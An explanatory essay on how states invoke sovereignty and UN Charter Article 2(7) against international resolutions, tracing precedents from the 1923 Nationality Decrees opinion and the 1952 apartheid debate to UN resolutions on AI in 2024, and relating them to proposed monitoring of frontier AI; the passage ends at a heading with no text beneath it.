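# Sovereignty objections to international statements and monitoring of frontier AI development

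## What does a state claim when it invokes sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's authority to govern its own territory and people without answering to any higher government. International law treats states as equals in this respect and leaves each a range of matters to decide as it pleases, which lawyers call its domestic jurisdiction or "reserved domain". A government that faces foreign criticism, a proposed international rule or a request for inspection often replies that the matter falls within this domain. Governments have long answered this way. Ivon Mingashang's proposal *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, annexed to the 2025 report of the UN's International Law Commission, lists more than sixty cases before UN bodies in which the principle came up, including apartheid in South Africa, Hungary, Tibet and Northern Ireland.

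Frontier AI is a newer area in which states might invoke sovereignty. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. Companies do most of that work, and the leading ones are concentrated in the United States and China. Sovereignty belongs to states, so a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek cannot invoke it on its own behalf. But its offices and data centres are on a state's territory and subject to that state's laws, and an international body that wants to learn about or change what happens there normally has to go through the government. The objections of the US and Chinese governments therefore carry unusual weight.

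### Article 2(7) and its exception

The usual legal basis for the objection is Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN. Under this clause, the Charter gives the UN no authority to "intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and members do not have to submit such matters to the Charter's procedures for settling disputes. The one exception is for "enforcement measures under Chapter VII".

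Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, or turn to military action. The target state cannot invoke Article 2(7) against these measures, even if the matter previously seemed domestic.

The exception is narrow. It covers enforcement measures, so on its wording a recommendation by the Council does not qualify. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto measures aimed at itself.

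The Charter defines neither "intervene" nor "domestic jurisdiction". Mingashang reports no decision by any UN body that defines either term generally. Governments have argued since the 1940s over whether debating a matter or making recommendations about it counts as intervention.

### What counts as domestic

The best-known test of domestic jurisdiction predates the UN. In November 1921, France and the local authorities in its North African protectorates issued decrees in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco that gave French nationality to people born there if they had a parent who was also born there and was subject to the French courts. Some of the people affected were British subjects, and Britain asked for arbitration. France refused, arguing that it had a sovereign right to decide who its nationals were and that no state had to arbitrate such a right. When Britain took the dispute to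 the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, France invoked the League's own domestic-jurisdiction clause. With both governments' agreement, the Council asked the world court of the time whether the clause applied.

In *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that nationality was in principle a domestic matter. But it called the boundary of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that "depends upon the development of international relations". On this test, a matter is domestic for as long as international law does not regulate it, so it can stop being domestic as international law grows.

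The judges accepted that a matter may "very closely concern the interests of more than one State" and still be one that a single state may decide alone. A matter ceases to be solely domestic when a state has a legal obligation to another state concerning it. If a state has promised another something about nationality, its freedom is limited to that extent, and a dispute over the promise is international. Britain relied on treaties of 1856 with Morocco and 1875 with Tunis. According to Melbourne Law School's case summary, *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, Britain argued that these treaties gave its subjects some exemption from local authority, which was incompatible with a new nationality. France replied that the treaties had lapsed. Deciding who was right required applying international law, so the judges concluded that the dispute was not solely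 domestic.

The judges did not rule on whether France could apply its decrees to British subjects. A state that loses the plea of domestic jurisdiction can no longer use it to keep other states out of the dispute, but it may still win on the merits.

A treaty moves a matter out of the domestic field only for the states that can rely on the treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other of every training run above a certain size. If Washington then failed to notify, it could not dismiss Beijing's complaint as meddling in its domestic affairs. Brazil, outside the treaty, would gain no right to be told anything, and the United States would keep its freedom over whatever the treaty left out. Customary law, the unwritten rules that grow from what states consistently do and accept as binding, can have the same effect for nearly all states at once. (One customary duty that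 may reach AI is the no-harm rule, under which a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states.)

Nationality has become less of a domestic matter since 1923. Laura van Waas, in a 2012 article that Melbourne Law School summarises, points to duties to prevent statelessness and to respect the right to a nationality without discrimination. A government could still call its nationality law a domestic matter, but it would have to explain away far more exceptions than France did.

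The 1923 test does not transfer perfectly to the UN, because the wording changed. The League's clause covered matters "solely" within domestic jurisdiction "by international law". The League Council decided whether a dispute was of that kind and, if it was, could make no recommendation. Article 2(7) replaces "solely" with "essentially", omits the reference to international law and does not specify who decides. These changes help an objecting state. But Article 2(7) forbids the UN to "intervene", whereas the League's clause expressly ruled out a recommendation, and this difference arguably helps the UN. The relative test survived the new wording. In 1954 the Institute of International Law, a learned society, defined the reserved domain as the activities in which international law does not bind a state's jurisdiction. The Institute added, in the text that Mingashang quotes, that the extent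 of this domain varies as the law develops.

### Intervention by other states

Article 2(7) restrains the UN, while a separate rule, the principle of non-intervention, restrains states in their dealings with each other. The two are easily confused. Mingashang, for example, places the principle in Article 2(7) and reasons that what binds the organisation must bind its members all the more. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, instead treated the rule between states as customary law that the Charter does not, as such, spell out. The Court's reading fits the text better, since Article 2(7) concerns what the Charter authorises the UN to do and what it requires members to submit to settlement.

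The fullest written version of the rule is resolution 2625, a declaration on friendly relations among states, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970). It bars every state from intervening, directly or indirectly, in another's internal or external affairs "for any reason whatever". It also forbids economic, political or other measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and affirms each state's right to choose its own political and economic system. Taken alone, some of this language would cover nearly any foreign pressure.

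In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice applied a tighter test. The act must bear on a matter that the target state may decide freely, and it must involve coercion. The United States had backed the contras, rebels fighting to overthrow Nicaragua's government. The court found that the United States meant to coerce that government on matters Nicaragua was free to decide, and held that the money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistical support were a clear breach. Strictly humanitarian aid would have been lawful. The court also declined to treat the economic measures Nicaragua complained of as a breach. Mingashang cites a 1993 note in which the UN Secretary-General saw no clear consensus on when economic coercion becomes improper.

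By that standard, a foreign minister does not intervene by calling another country's AI rules reckless, but a government would if it paid saboteurs to wreck another country's data centres to force it to change its AI policy. Trade pressure over AI falls somewhere between these cases, and the law on it is unsettled.

### Recommendations, treaties and orders

The force of a sovereignty objection also depends on what the international body is trying to produce. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss questions and make recommendations. It cannot order a member to do anything, except on the organisation's own business, such as its budget. A resolution that only recommends or declares is non-binding, meaning that it creates no legal duty by itself. The same is usually true of a declaration that governments endorse at a summit.

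A treaty creates duties only for the states that accept it. A Security Council decision binds all UN members, including those that voted against it or had no seat on the Council, because when they joined they agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out such decisions.

Non-binding texts can gain legal weight over time. Resolution 2625 created no duties by itself, yet in 1986 the International Court of Justice used it as evidence that states accepted non-intervention as law. When the United States voted for an earlier declaration on the same subject in 1965, it put on record that it considered the text "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". It made no such statement about Resolution 2625 in 1970, and the judges remarked on the difference. A government worried about the later legal effect of a non-binding AI declaration therefore has a reason to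 state its position early, and the American example suggests that it can do so while voting in favour.

### Watching and entering

Monitoring means regularly gathering information about what a state or company does. It ranges from a company's reports about itself to satellite pictures of a building site. Inspection is the more intrusive form, in which outsiders enter a site or examine its equipment and records.

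For sovereignty, there is a large difference between observing a data centre by satellite and inspecting it on site. A government can photograph a new data centre from orbit without anyone's permission. Arms-control negotiators call such satellites, along with a state's other sensors and intelligence, national technical means. To learn what the chips inside the building are training, somebody probably has to go in or see the records, and going in requires the host state's permission.

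The law against entering another state's territory without its consent is firm. Britain's navy had swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent, and in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 Britain claimed a right to intervene to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim, and in 1986 it quoted its earlier reasons, including the warning that such a right would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Consent removes this objection. In resolution 2625, the UN General Assembly declared that a dispute-settlement procedure to which states have freely agreed is compatible with their sovereign equality. The same reasoning covers an inspection agreement, since a state exercises its sovereignty whether it admits inspectors under a treaty or declines to sign one.

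### Three different claims

A minister who tells a conference that AI is a matter of national sovereignty may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different reply.

A state that invokes sovereignty may be making a competence objection, meaning that the international body has no legal power to deal with the matter. For example, if the General Assembly is about to debate a resolution urging states to pause the training of models above a certain size, a delegate might move to strike the item from the agenda because the licensing of software companies is a domestic affair. Lawyers can respond that a treaty or customary duty already covers the subject, or that a recommendation is not an intervention. But if the objection is sound, it defeats the resolution whatever its merits, and even a delegate who agrees with the whole draft would have to oppose it.

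A state can refuse consent without giving any reason, legal or otherwise. Suppose a dozen governments open a treaty that would let a joint inspectorate into large data centres, and a country with many such data centres does not sign. Citing the 1923 opinion against it would be irrelevant, because the country has made no claim about where domestic jurisdiction ends. Better terms might persuade it to sign, such as access to the other parties' sites in return or stronger protection for trade secrets. If the country signed and later turned the inspectors away, however, it would be breaking an obligation, and the other parties could demand that it comply. Without a prior promise, the legal way to override a refusal is a binding Security Council decision, which a permanent member can veto.

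The remaining possibility is a policy objection, the view that national rules are better than international ones, whatever the law allows. An official might argue that her country's testing institute understands the models better than any UN panel could, and that international rules would be out of date by the day they were adopted. She may be right, but that depends on evidence rather than legal argument, for instance evidence on how well the national tests catch dangerous behaviour, or on whether the country can protect itself from models trained elsewhere. A government that holds this view could still concede that the Assembly is free to debate AI, and even vote for a declaration it considers harmless.

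Governments have little reason to keep these claims apart, because a policy preference sounds weightier when presented as a legal right and a refusal sounds less stubborn when presented as a principle. One way to distinguish the claims is to imagine a different proposal. If the draft resolution praised the objecting country's own AI rules, a policy objection ought to disappear, while a sincere competence objection would remain. If the proposal required neither a signature nor access, the government would have nothing to refuse.

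## Has the domestic-jurisdiction clause ever stopped a non-binding resolution?

In October 1952 South Africa asked the UN General Assembly to rule that the Assembly could not even discuss apartheid, the system of laws by which a white government separated the country's races and denied most of the population political rights. The objection was almost entirely about the Assembly's legal competence, since nobody wanted South Africa to sign a treaty or let anyone into the country, and its delegate sought a decision on the law before the Assembly heard the merits. The Assembly rejected the request, debated apartheid that autumn, and passed two resolutions on it in December.

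The domestic-jurisdiction clause has rarely, if ever, stopped or weakened a non-binding text by its own legal force. Governments have repeatedly invoked it, and such texts have sometimes failed or been weakened afterwards. But the objectors needed votes, and they often got them from governments that disliked the text for other reasons.

### The debate of 17 October 1952

Thirteen Asian and Arab governments, including India, had proposed the item in September. *The Question of Race Conflict in South Africa* (1952), a UN General Assembly committee report, records that they did so because they considered the racial conflict both a threat to international peace and a flagrant violation of human rights.

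South Africa's delegate, Jooste, wanted to block the item before it was debated. He said that once a committee began debating a subject, he had found it nearly impossible to get a clear decision on whether the UN had any right to deal with it. He therefore invoked rule 80 of the Assembly's procedure, which puts a motion about competence to the vote before the proposal it concerns. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *381st Plenary Meeting*, gives his argument at length.

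Jooste began with the wording of Article 2(7). He argued that because "nothing" in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in domestic matters, no other article could do so, including the articles on human rights. The drafters had written one exception, for enforcement measures, and he argued that they would have written another for human rights if they had wanted one. He added that small countries without a veto had no other protection.

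He then turned to the San Francisco conference of 1945, where governments negotiated the Charter. Some delegates wanted to allow intervention when essential liberties were clearly violated. Herbert Evatt of Australia opposed them, arguing that every country at the conference had internal problems in which it could not permit outside interference. John Foster Dulles of the United States described the clause as a principle binding on every organ of the UN. The UN was to deal with economic and social problems as well as disputes between states, and governments wanted a check on this wide remit, so the drafters moved the clause from the chapter on settling disputes to the Charter's opening principles.

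Dulles had also defended the choice of "essentially" over "solely". He pointed out that hardly anything was solely domestic any more, so the older word would have protected very little. He also objected to defining domestic matters by international law. The Charter is itself a treaty. If a subject stops being domestic once a treaty deals with it, then employment, health, education and everything else the Charter mentions stopped being domestic when the Charter came into force, and the clause protects nothing.

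The relative test of 1923 can survive that argument because it depends on whether a state has an actual obligation to another state, and a Charter article that merely names a subject need not create one. Much of the delegates' debate in 1952 was about whether the Charter's human rights articles create such an obligation.

### Can a body without power to command intervene?

In 1948, India's delegate argued for a narrow sense of "intervention", saying it was a technical term for dictatorial interference and did not cover passing a resolution. Jooste's most interesting argument answered this by defending the wide sense, in which intervention is any interference, including debate and recommendations.

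Jooste called the Indian argument "ingenious, but entirely misleading". He said a different paragraph of the Charter already forbade states to interfere dictatorially in each other's affairs. Article 2(7) restrains the UN, including the General Assembly, which can only discuss and recommend. If "intervene" meant only dictating, the clause would forbid the Assembly to do something it already had no power to do. For the clause to restrain the Assembly at all, the word had to cover debate and recommendations. The exception for enforcement also seemed to fit, since it concerns the Security Council, which can give orders.

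This is a good argument, and the delegates on the other side never fully answered it. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile came closest. Jooste had cited a statement, approved at San Francisco, that nothing in the Charter's chapter on economic and social co-operation authorised intervention in domestic affairs. Santa Cruz read it to mean that the UN could not oblige a state to act. He said it could not have been meant to stop the Assembly discussing a state's conduct, because Articles 10 and 14 expressly let the Assembly discuss and recommend. But those articles would still be useful if the Assembly kept to international matters, so they do not show that it may debate domestic ones.

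Santa Cruz's other argument, that apartheid was no longer a domestic matter, was stronger. He said that lawyers had tried to list the matters that belonged to states alone, but events kept making the lists obsolete. The slave trade and drug trafficking had once been on them, and human rights had come off when governments signed the Charter. He also insisted that the accused state could not be the sole judge of whether a matter was domestic, since any government could then escape its obligations by declaring them domestic.

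Britain took South Africa's side. Its delegate, Sir Gladwyn Jebb, who had helped to prepare the Charter, accepted that individual governments could criticise South Africa and that delegates could mention apartheid in the Assembly's general debate. But he thought the Assembly intervened when it put a country's internal affairs on the agenda, discussed them and tried to indicate what policy the country should follow. He worried that if effects outside a country's borders were enough to justify this, the UN could take up anything, because practically everything a country does has such effects. He gave tariffs and immigration as examples.

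India's Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit replied that the only question that day was whether to admit an item for debate. Article 2(7) might apply to the terms of a resolution, she said, but nobody was proposing one yet. Fadhil al-Jamali of Iraq made the moral case more bluntly, asking whether the other members would have no right to tell a country to stop if it passed a law ordering genocide.

Several delegates also cited their opponents' past positions against them. Jooste reminded India that in 1949 it had asked the Security Council to drop the question of Hyderabad, a princely state that India had absorbed, because debates in New York inflamed passions at home. Santa Cruz reminded Britain that in the same year it had supported a resolution against the Soviet Union for refusing to let Soviet women leave with their foreign husbands.

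### What the votes decided

The Assembly did not vote on Jooste's motion that day. Santa Cruz objected that members could not decide their competence over an item before it was on the agenda. The Assembly's president, Lester Pearson of Canada, ruled that they could. Mexico's delegate then pointed out that Pearson had allowed only three speakers on each side, which was the rule for agenda questions, whereas every delegation had a right to speak in a debate on competence. The Soviet delegate agreed in stronger language. Pearson put his ruling to a vote and lost 41 to 10, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly then placed apartheid on the agenda by 45 to 6, again with 8 abstentions.

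Neither vote settled whether the Assembly was competent. The first was about the order of business. China's delegate, for example, thought South Africa was entitled to a vote on competence, and opposed Pearson only because of the limit on speakers. He also doubted the question had a single answer, since the Assembly might be competent in some respects or to a certain degree. In the second vote, Brazil supported debate but expressly reserved its view on whether the Assembly could make recommendations afterwards. The United States backed Pearson's ruling and then voted to take up the item.

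South Africa later got the vote it wanted on competence, and this happened twice. The table gives the main votes of that autumn. The third was in a committee of all the members, and the others were in the full Assembly.

| Date in 1952 | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Uphold the ruling that competence comes first | 10 | 41 | 8 |
| 17 October | Put apartheid on the agenda | 45 | 6 | 8 |
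| 20 November | Declare the Assembly not competent to consider the item | 6 | 45 | 8 |
| 5 December | Declare it not competent to adopt the two draft resolutions | 6 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 December | Create a commission to study South Africa's racial situation | 35 | 17 | 7 |
| 5 December | Adopt the resolution containing the commission | 35 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 December | Adopt a general resolution on racial equality | 24 | 1 | 34 |

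Only Australia, Belgium, Britain, France and Luxembourg voted with South Africa on the legal question in November. By rejecting the December motion, the members decided that they could adopt these two texts. This was a political body's decision about its own powers, and no court reviewed it, although New Zealand had suggested asking the International Court of Justice.

The vote on the commission was much closer. On important questions, the UN General Assembly needs two thirds of the votes cast for and against, and abstentions do not count. Only eight states opposed the commission in committee in November, but 17 did when the full Assembly voted on 5 December, because governments such as Britain, France and Belgium had moved from abstaining to voting no. France's delegate explained that abstaining had been enough while the committee was still studying the matter, but not now that the Assembly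 was taking a final decision. The commission received 35 of 52 votes, and one more vote against it from any of the seven abstainers would have defeated it. Ordinary opposition to this one paragraph therefore came much closer to succeeding than South Africa's claim that the Assembly had no power, which failed by a margin of 37, and some of that opposition came from governments that rejected the claim.

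The objection also changed the resolution's wording. At Brazil's suggestion, the sponsors told the commission to work "with due regard to" Article 2(7), and at Mexico's they added references to the Charter's human rights articles. The resolution therefore cited the provisions each side relied on without saying how they related to each other.

### Objectors who voted yes

Governments often voted differently from what they had said about the clause. *The Authority of the United Nations to 'Intervene'* (Gilmour, 1965), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, compares their statements and votes across nearly twenty years of Assembly debates.

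He found that 23 states, from both sides of the Cold War, had at some point claimed the UN could not deal with a matter at all because it was domestic. Britain said this about Cyprus, France about Algeria and the Soviet Union about Hungary. By his count, only eight states had argued for the narrow sense with any conviction: Ceylon, Ecuador, Egypt, Guatemala, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and, less clearly, Burma.

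Even these governments were not always consistent. Egypt argued that a recommendation on Algeria could not be intervention, but invoked Article 2(7) when it faced a possible UN inquiry into trade union rights. Greece, which was not among the eight, denied in 1953 that the Assembly could make recommendations on apartheid. A year later, when it wanted the Assembly to take up Cyprus, it adopted the narrow sense of "intervention".

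Mexico, Panama, Guatemala and Uruguay tried a third approach in 1946, when the Assembly was considering measures against Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain. They argued that intervention meant arbitrary action by one state, or a few, against another, so collective action under the Charter was not intervention. Gilmour thought this specious, and he was surely right, because Article 2(7) limits the UN itself and everything the UN does is collective.

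His main finding is that many governments that condemned any recommendation on a domestic matter came to take part in the debates anyway, and then voted for mild recommendations. In the 1946 debate on Spain, ten states, including Britain and the United States, opposed or seemed to oppose a collective break in relations as intervention, but were willing to support some weaker text. Over the years, governments on the other side still held that debate was harmless, but some refused to vote for paragraphs they thought went too far. In practice, both groups had begun to consider the specific measures in each text.

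In 1957, during the long dispute over people of Indian origin in South Africa, the UN General Assembly appealed to South Africa to negotiate with India and Pakistan. The vote was 64 to none, with 15 abstentions, including Canada and New Zealand. The 1958 resolution repeated the appeal but stated that talks would not prejudice South Africa's legal position. Canada and New Zealand voted for it, and it passed by 69 to none, with 10 abstentions. New Zealand's delegate said the Assembly could proclaim standards of conduct but not impose them. He welcomed the draft's moderation and saw no value in adopting texts that South Africa was bound to find unpalatable.

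The sovereignty objection weakened this resolution but did not stop it. To satisfy doubters, the sponsors moved towards a text that asked for little and that almost everyone could accept. South Africa had not answered the letters India and Pakistan sent after the previous appeal. A few years later Britain, which had abstained in both years, conceded that the matter was no longer essentially domestic.

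In December 1952, the strictest objectors declined to support even a general resolution whose operative part named no country and only called on all members to bring their policies into line with their Charter obligations on human rights. Britain's delegate said his government agreed with the resolution's principles, but he abstained because, in his government's view, the debate that produced it should never have taken place. Belgium and France reasoned the same way.

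The Soviet wives affair of 1949 is harder to reconcile with any legal theory. The Assembly told Moscow to withdraw specific measures, which was stronger than most of what it asked of South Africa. Britain and France voted in favour. Britain's delegate said he would support asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion if the case raised a legal question, but when Australia proposed doing so, he opposed it because he said the complaint was about human rights and not law. The Soviet Union and its allies called the matter domestic, although in 1952 they voted against South Africa's plea of domestic jurisdiction. Gilmour found it hard to avoid the impression that politics had outweighed the law.

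From this he concluded that by 1965 members had tacitly agreed that Article 2(7) did not forbid debate or certain mild recommendations, namely general appeals to reconsider a policy in the light of the Charter and calls to negotiate. He admitted that no government had formally given up the wide sense, and that any of them could return to it when convenient.

The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for "agreement", because a government can vote for a mild text to avoid embarrassment or please an ally without changing its mind about the law. Gilmour himself noted that only a minority of members had ever said what they thought "intervene" meant. Still, governments that repeatedly help pass one kind of resolution find it awkward to call the next one illegal.

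### What the drafters meant

Gilmour held that the drafters intended the wide sense, and that their records and the structure of the Charter left no reasonable doubt about it. But he thought it had become a bad rule, because people had come to look to the UN for help with problems of every kind, and an Assembly that could not discuss a country's internal crisis could not offer to mediate in it. He proposed that members openly agree to stop treating debate and helpful recommendations as intervention, provided that neither put pressure on the state concerned. Under his proposal, a resolution aimed at detaching part of a country's territory against its will would still be unlawful.

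Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, was the leading advocate of the narrow sense. In the passages that Gilmour quotes, Lauterpacht defined intervention as a peremptory demand accompanied by enforcement or the threat of it. Discussion, study, inquiry and recommendation do not meet that definition, even when the UN addresses them to one named state. They may shape a government's attitude and expose it to the pressure of world opinion, but no government has a legal duty to follow a recommendation.

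Lauterpacht accepted the consequence that Jooste had called absurd, which was that the clause barely limits the UN. On his reading, it places almost no limit on the Assembly, because the Assembly normally cannot intervene. He allowed a possible exception for a recommendation that puts direct pressure on a state and is likely to be followed by enforcement. The clause places little limit on the Security Council either, since a matter serious enough for the Council to act on has usually stopped being domestic. The only useful purpose he found for the clause was to prevent the UN from legislating directly on matters such as tariffs and the admission of foreigners.

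Gilmour objected, as Jooste had, that governments do not usually write a fundamental principle in order to forbid almost nothing. He also found a difficulty in Lauterpacht's later work. In a 1955 separate opinion on South West Africa, Lauterpacht wrote that a state need not follow the Assembly's recommendations but must consider them in good faith, and that a state that persistently ignored them might eventually move from acting improperly to acting illegally. Lauterpacht was writing about a territory under international supervision, so his point may not apply to a state's own affairs. If it does, recommendations have some legal force, and it is harder to argue that they can never be intervention.

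Other scholars took a middle position. In their 1949 commentary on the Charter, Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro thought that discussion was not intervention, but that creating a commission of inquiry or making a recommendation was. If apartheid was a domestic matter, their reading would have allowed the October 1952 debate but ruled out the December commission. With one important exception, apparently Hans Kelsen, all the writers Gilmour surveyed accepted that a general recommendation, addressed to every member on a problem common to all, does not intervene in anyone's affairs. The governments of Britain, France and Belgium took a stricter view on that point.

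The commission that the Assembly set up in 1952 reported the following year that most UN members took "intervene" to mean dictatorial interference, and that the San Francisco conference had used the word in the same sense. Gilmour rejected both claims because they were contradicted by the conference records and by most of the governments that had spoken on the question. One of the three commissioners, Santa Cruz, had argued the case against South Africa in October, which may be relevant.

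Gilmour and Jooste therefore have the stronger historical argument, but it helps an objecting state less than one might expect, because a majority of the Assembly's members decides what the Assembly may do. A government with a sound argument about 1945 still loses if it has six votes and the other side has forty-five, even if the other side's argument is weak.

### Winning by votes

The same arithmetic can favour the objector. In 1954 Indonesia brought its dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea to the Assembly. The Netherlands had transferred sovereignty over the rest of its East Indies in 1949, and the two governments had agreed to settle West New Guinea's status within a year but had failed to do so. The draft resolution was very mild. It expressed the hope that the two governments would keep looking for a solution and asked them to report back.

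Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg and Turkey replied that the matter was within Dutch domestic jurisdiction. The debate went ahead anyway, and the draft passed in committee by 34 votes to 14, with 10 abstentions (roll-call in Gilmour). The same count in the full Assembly would have comfortably met the two-thirds requirement, but by then opposition to the main paragraph had grown to 23 states. The paragraph therefore needed 46 votes in favour, more than the UN's 60 members could supply, and no part of the text passed.

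Most of the new opponents objected on grounds other than the Assembly's competence. Canada, Norway and the Dominican Republic were among those that feared the resolution would amount to deciding the legal dispute in Indonesia's favour. Chile and others doubted that it was wise. Gilmour found the result odd, since governments that cared a great deal about domestic jurisdiction had accepted similar appeals elsewhere. It is less odd if the competence objection was only one of several reasons for voting no. That objection brought in about half a dozen votes, but the Netherlands and its supporters needed more than a third of the vote to defeat the resolution. The next year, with talks under way, the Assembly adopted without objection a hopeful text on the same dispute that both governments had seen beforehand.

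Objectors can also avoid the legal question by using procedure. In the Assembly's 1951–52 session, Poland proposed that the Assembly's president use his influence concerning death sentences in Spain. The committee decided by 28 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions, that the proposal was outside the agenda item. It never decided whether it had the power to adopt the proposal.

### The death penalty

The sovereignty argument has since both succeeded and failed in a much longer dispute over the death penalty. In 1994 a committee of the Assembly considered a draft that encouraged states to think about suspending executions. Singapore proposed an amendment affirming each state's sovereign right to decide its own penalties, and the committee accepted it. Many of the draft's supporters then abstained because they thought the amended text wasn't worth adopting. It failed, with 36 votes for, 44 against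 and 74 abstentions.

In December 2007, the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 54, with 29 abstentions, to call for a moratorium on executions with a view to abolishing the death penalty. Early in 2008, 58 governments told the Secretary-General in a joint letter that they dissociated themselves from the resolution and objected to any attempt to impose a moratorium on them. Opponents sent similar letters after later resolutions.

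A letter of this kind cannot undo a vote, but it puts the state's objection on record. That can matter legally, because a resolution may later count as evidence of customary law, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming may avoid being bound by it. Such letters also make it harder to describe the Assembly's majority as a consensus of the world's governments.

In 2016 Singapore and its allies again won an amendment. The committee voted 76 to 72, with 26 abstentions, to open the resolution with a paragraph reaffirming the sovereign right of all countries to develop their own legal systems and determine appropriate penalties, in accordance with their obligations under international law. This time the supporters of the moratorium voted for the amended text despite the change, and it passed in the Assembly by 117 votes to 40, with 31 abstentions. Singapore still voted against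 it. Later versions have kept the paragraph, and in December 2024 the resolution passed by 130 votes to 32, with 22 abstentions.

Very similar language defeated a resolution in 1994 but did little harm to the one in 2016, because the supporters had changed. Many of them saw the sovereignty paragraph as a defeat in 1994, but in 2016 they treated it as an acceptable concession. The paragraph does limit what anyone can claim for the resolution, because a government that carries out executions can cite it in reply. But the Assembly still repeats the call for a moratorium every two years, and more states now vote for it. Singapore's continued opposition also suggests that it objected to the policy at least as much as to the Assembly's powers.

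### Xinjiang

In 2022 China prevented a UN debate, which South Africa had failed to do in 1952. At the end of August, the UN's human rights office published a report on Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people. The office found serious human rights violations and said they might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other governments then asked the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, to debate the report at its next session. They did not propose a condemnation or an inquiry.

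On 6 October 2022 the Council rejected the proposal by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. A simple majority was enough here, so three abstainers could have reversed the result by voting in favour. China's ambassador had warned the other members that if China was the target today, any developing country could be the target tomorrow. Australia's Richard Casey made a similar appeal to the Assembly in 1952, when he asked delegates to imagine which of their own affairs they would resent having others discuss. The side making this appeal received six votes in 1952 and 19 in 2022. Support for China surely also came from other sources, including trade, loans and dislike of the governments behind the proposal, and the vote count doesn't show how much each contributed.

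The Council declined to schedule a debate on Xinjiang, but it did not rule that Xinjiang was a domestic matter, just as the Assembly had made no such ruling on West New Guinea. The human rights office's report stayed public, and at the end of the month 50 governments condemned China's conduct in Xinjiang in a joint statement at the General Assembly. Jebb would not have objected to that statement, since he thought individual governments were perfectly entitled to criticise. But China had avoided a formal debate in the UN's main human rights body by a majority of two.

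### The argument today

Lawyers still disagree about what the clause forbids. The coercion test in the Nicaragua judgment belongs to the customary rule between states, so it does not settle whether the clause should be read narrowly. Marco Roscini, in *International Law and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (2024), distinguishes that rule from Article 2(7). According to Mingashang's summary, Roscini holds that the Charter's prohibition applies to UN organs, whose actions need not be coercive to be unlawful.

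If Roscini is right, Jooste's reading is still tenable. When a government objects to a UN resolution today, the usual reply is that a recommendation coerces nobody. The government can answer that Article 2(7) never required coercion. It would still have to show that the matter is essentially domestic and explain why a recommendation counts as intervention, since the rule may require more than talk even if it does not require coercion. It would also have to account for several decades of resolutions that other governments, and often its own, helped to pass.

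In a 2025 proposal, Mingashang asks the International Law Commission to study the principle of non-intervention because its exact content and limits remain unclear. He describes state practice as abundant but contradictory, and says experts and governments recognise the principle in spirit but are deeply divided over its scope. He lists "intervention" and "coercion" among the concepts that need defining. He leaves open whether the Commission should write down existing law or develop new rules. The choice matters a good deal for Article 2(7), because codifying the drafters' intentions would probably lead to a position close to Jooste's, unlike codifying the Assembly's practice since 1952.

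## Who has used sovereignty against AI statements, and with what result?

Since early 2025 the United States has opposed much of the UN's work on AI, often in the name of sovereignty, but that work has gone ahead. American officials have mainly argued that national rules are better, or announced that Washington will not accept international ones. They have relied much less on the legal argument South Africa made in 1952, that the UN has no power to take up the subject. China talks about sovereignty at least as much, but it wants the UN to do more. It objects to other governments using their lead in technology to control what everyone else can have.

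### The consensus of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States drafted the first, in March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI for development. China drafted the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Each government backed the other's text. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* that 140 countries supported the Chinese resolution.

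Governments had little to object to in either text, because both dealt only with civilian AI and made recommendations that states could implement through their own laws or ignore. Their easy passage is therefore weak evidence of how governments would receive a resolution asking them to limit training or admit inspectors.

The United States did not object to discussing AI at the UN in December 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for convening the meeting and for its leadership in AI governance. Nine months later, a new administration told the same Council that it rejected global governance of AI. The UN Charter had not changed in between, which suggests that the later American objections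 came more from policy than from a settled view of the law.

Russia raised a legal objection in September 2024, as world leaders were about to adopt the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments on peace, development and the UN itself. An annex, the Global Digital Compact, called for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Russia and a few allies proposed a last-minute amendment stating that the UN system would not intervene in matters essentially within any state's domestic jurisdiction, wording taken from Article 2(7). The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote.

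Russia has therefore used the domestic-jurisdiction clause against a text that covers AI. But AI was a small part of the Pact, and the amendment did not claim that AI was a domestic matter. It would have applied the clause to the whole document, much as Brazil's "due regard" wording did to the apartheid resolution. The other members avoided saying whether Russia was right, since they voted only to take no action on the amendment.

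### Two refusals in Paris

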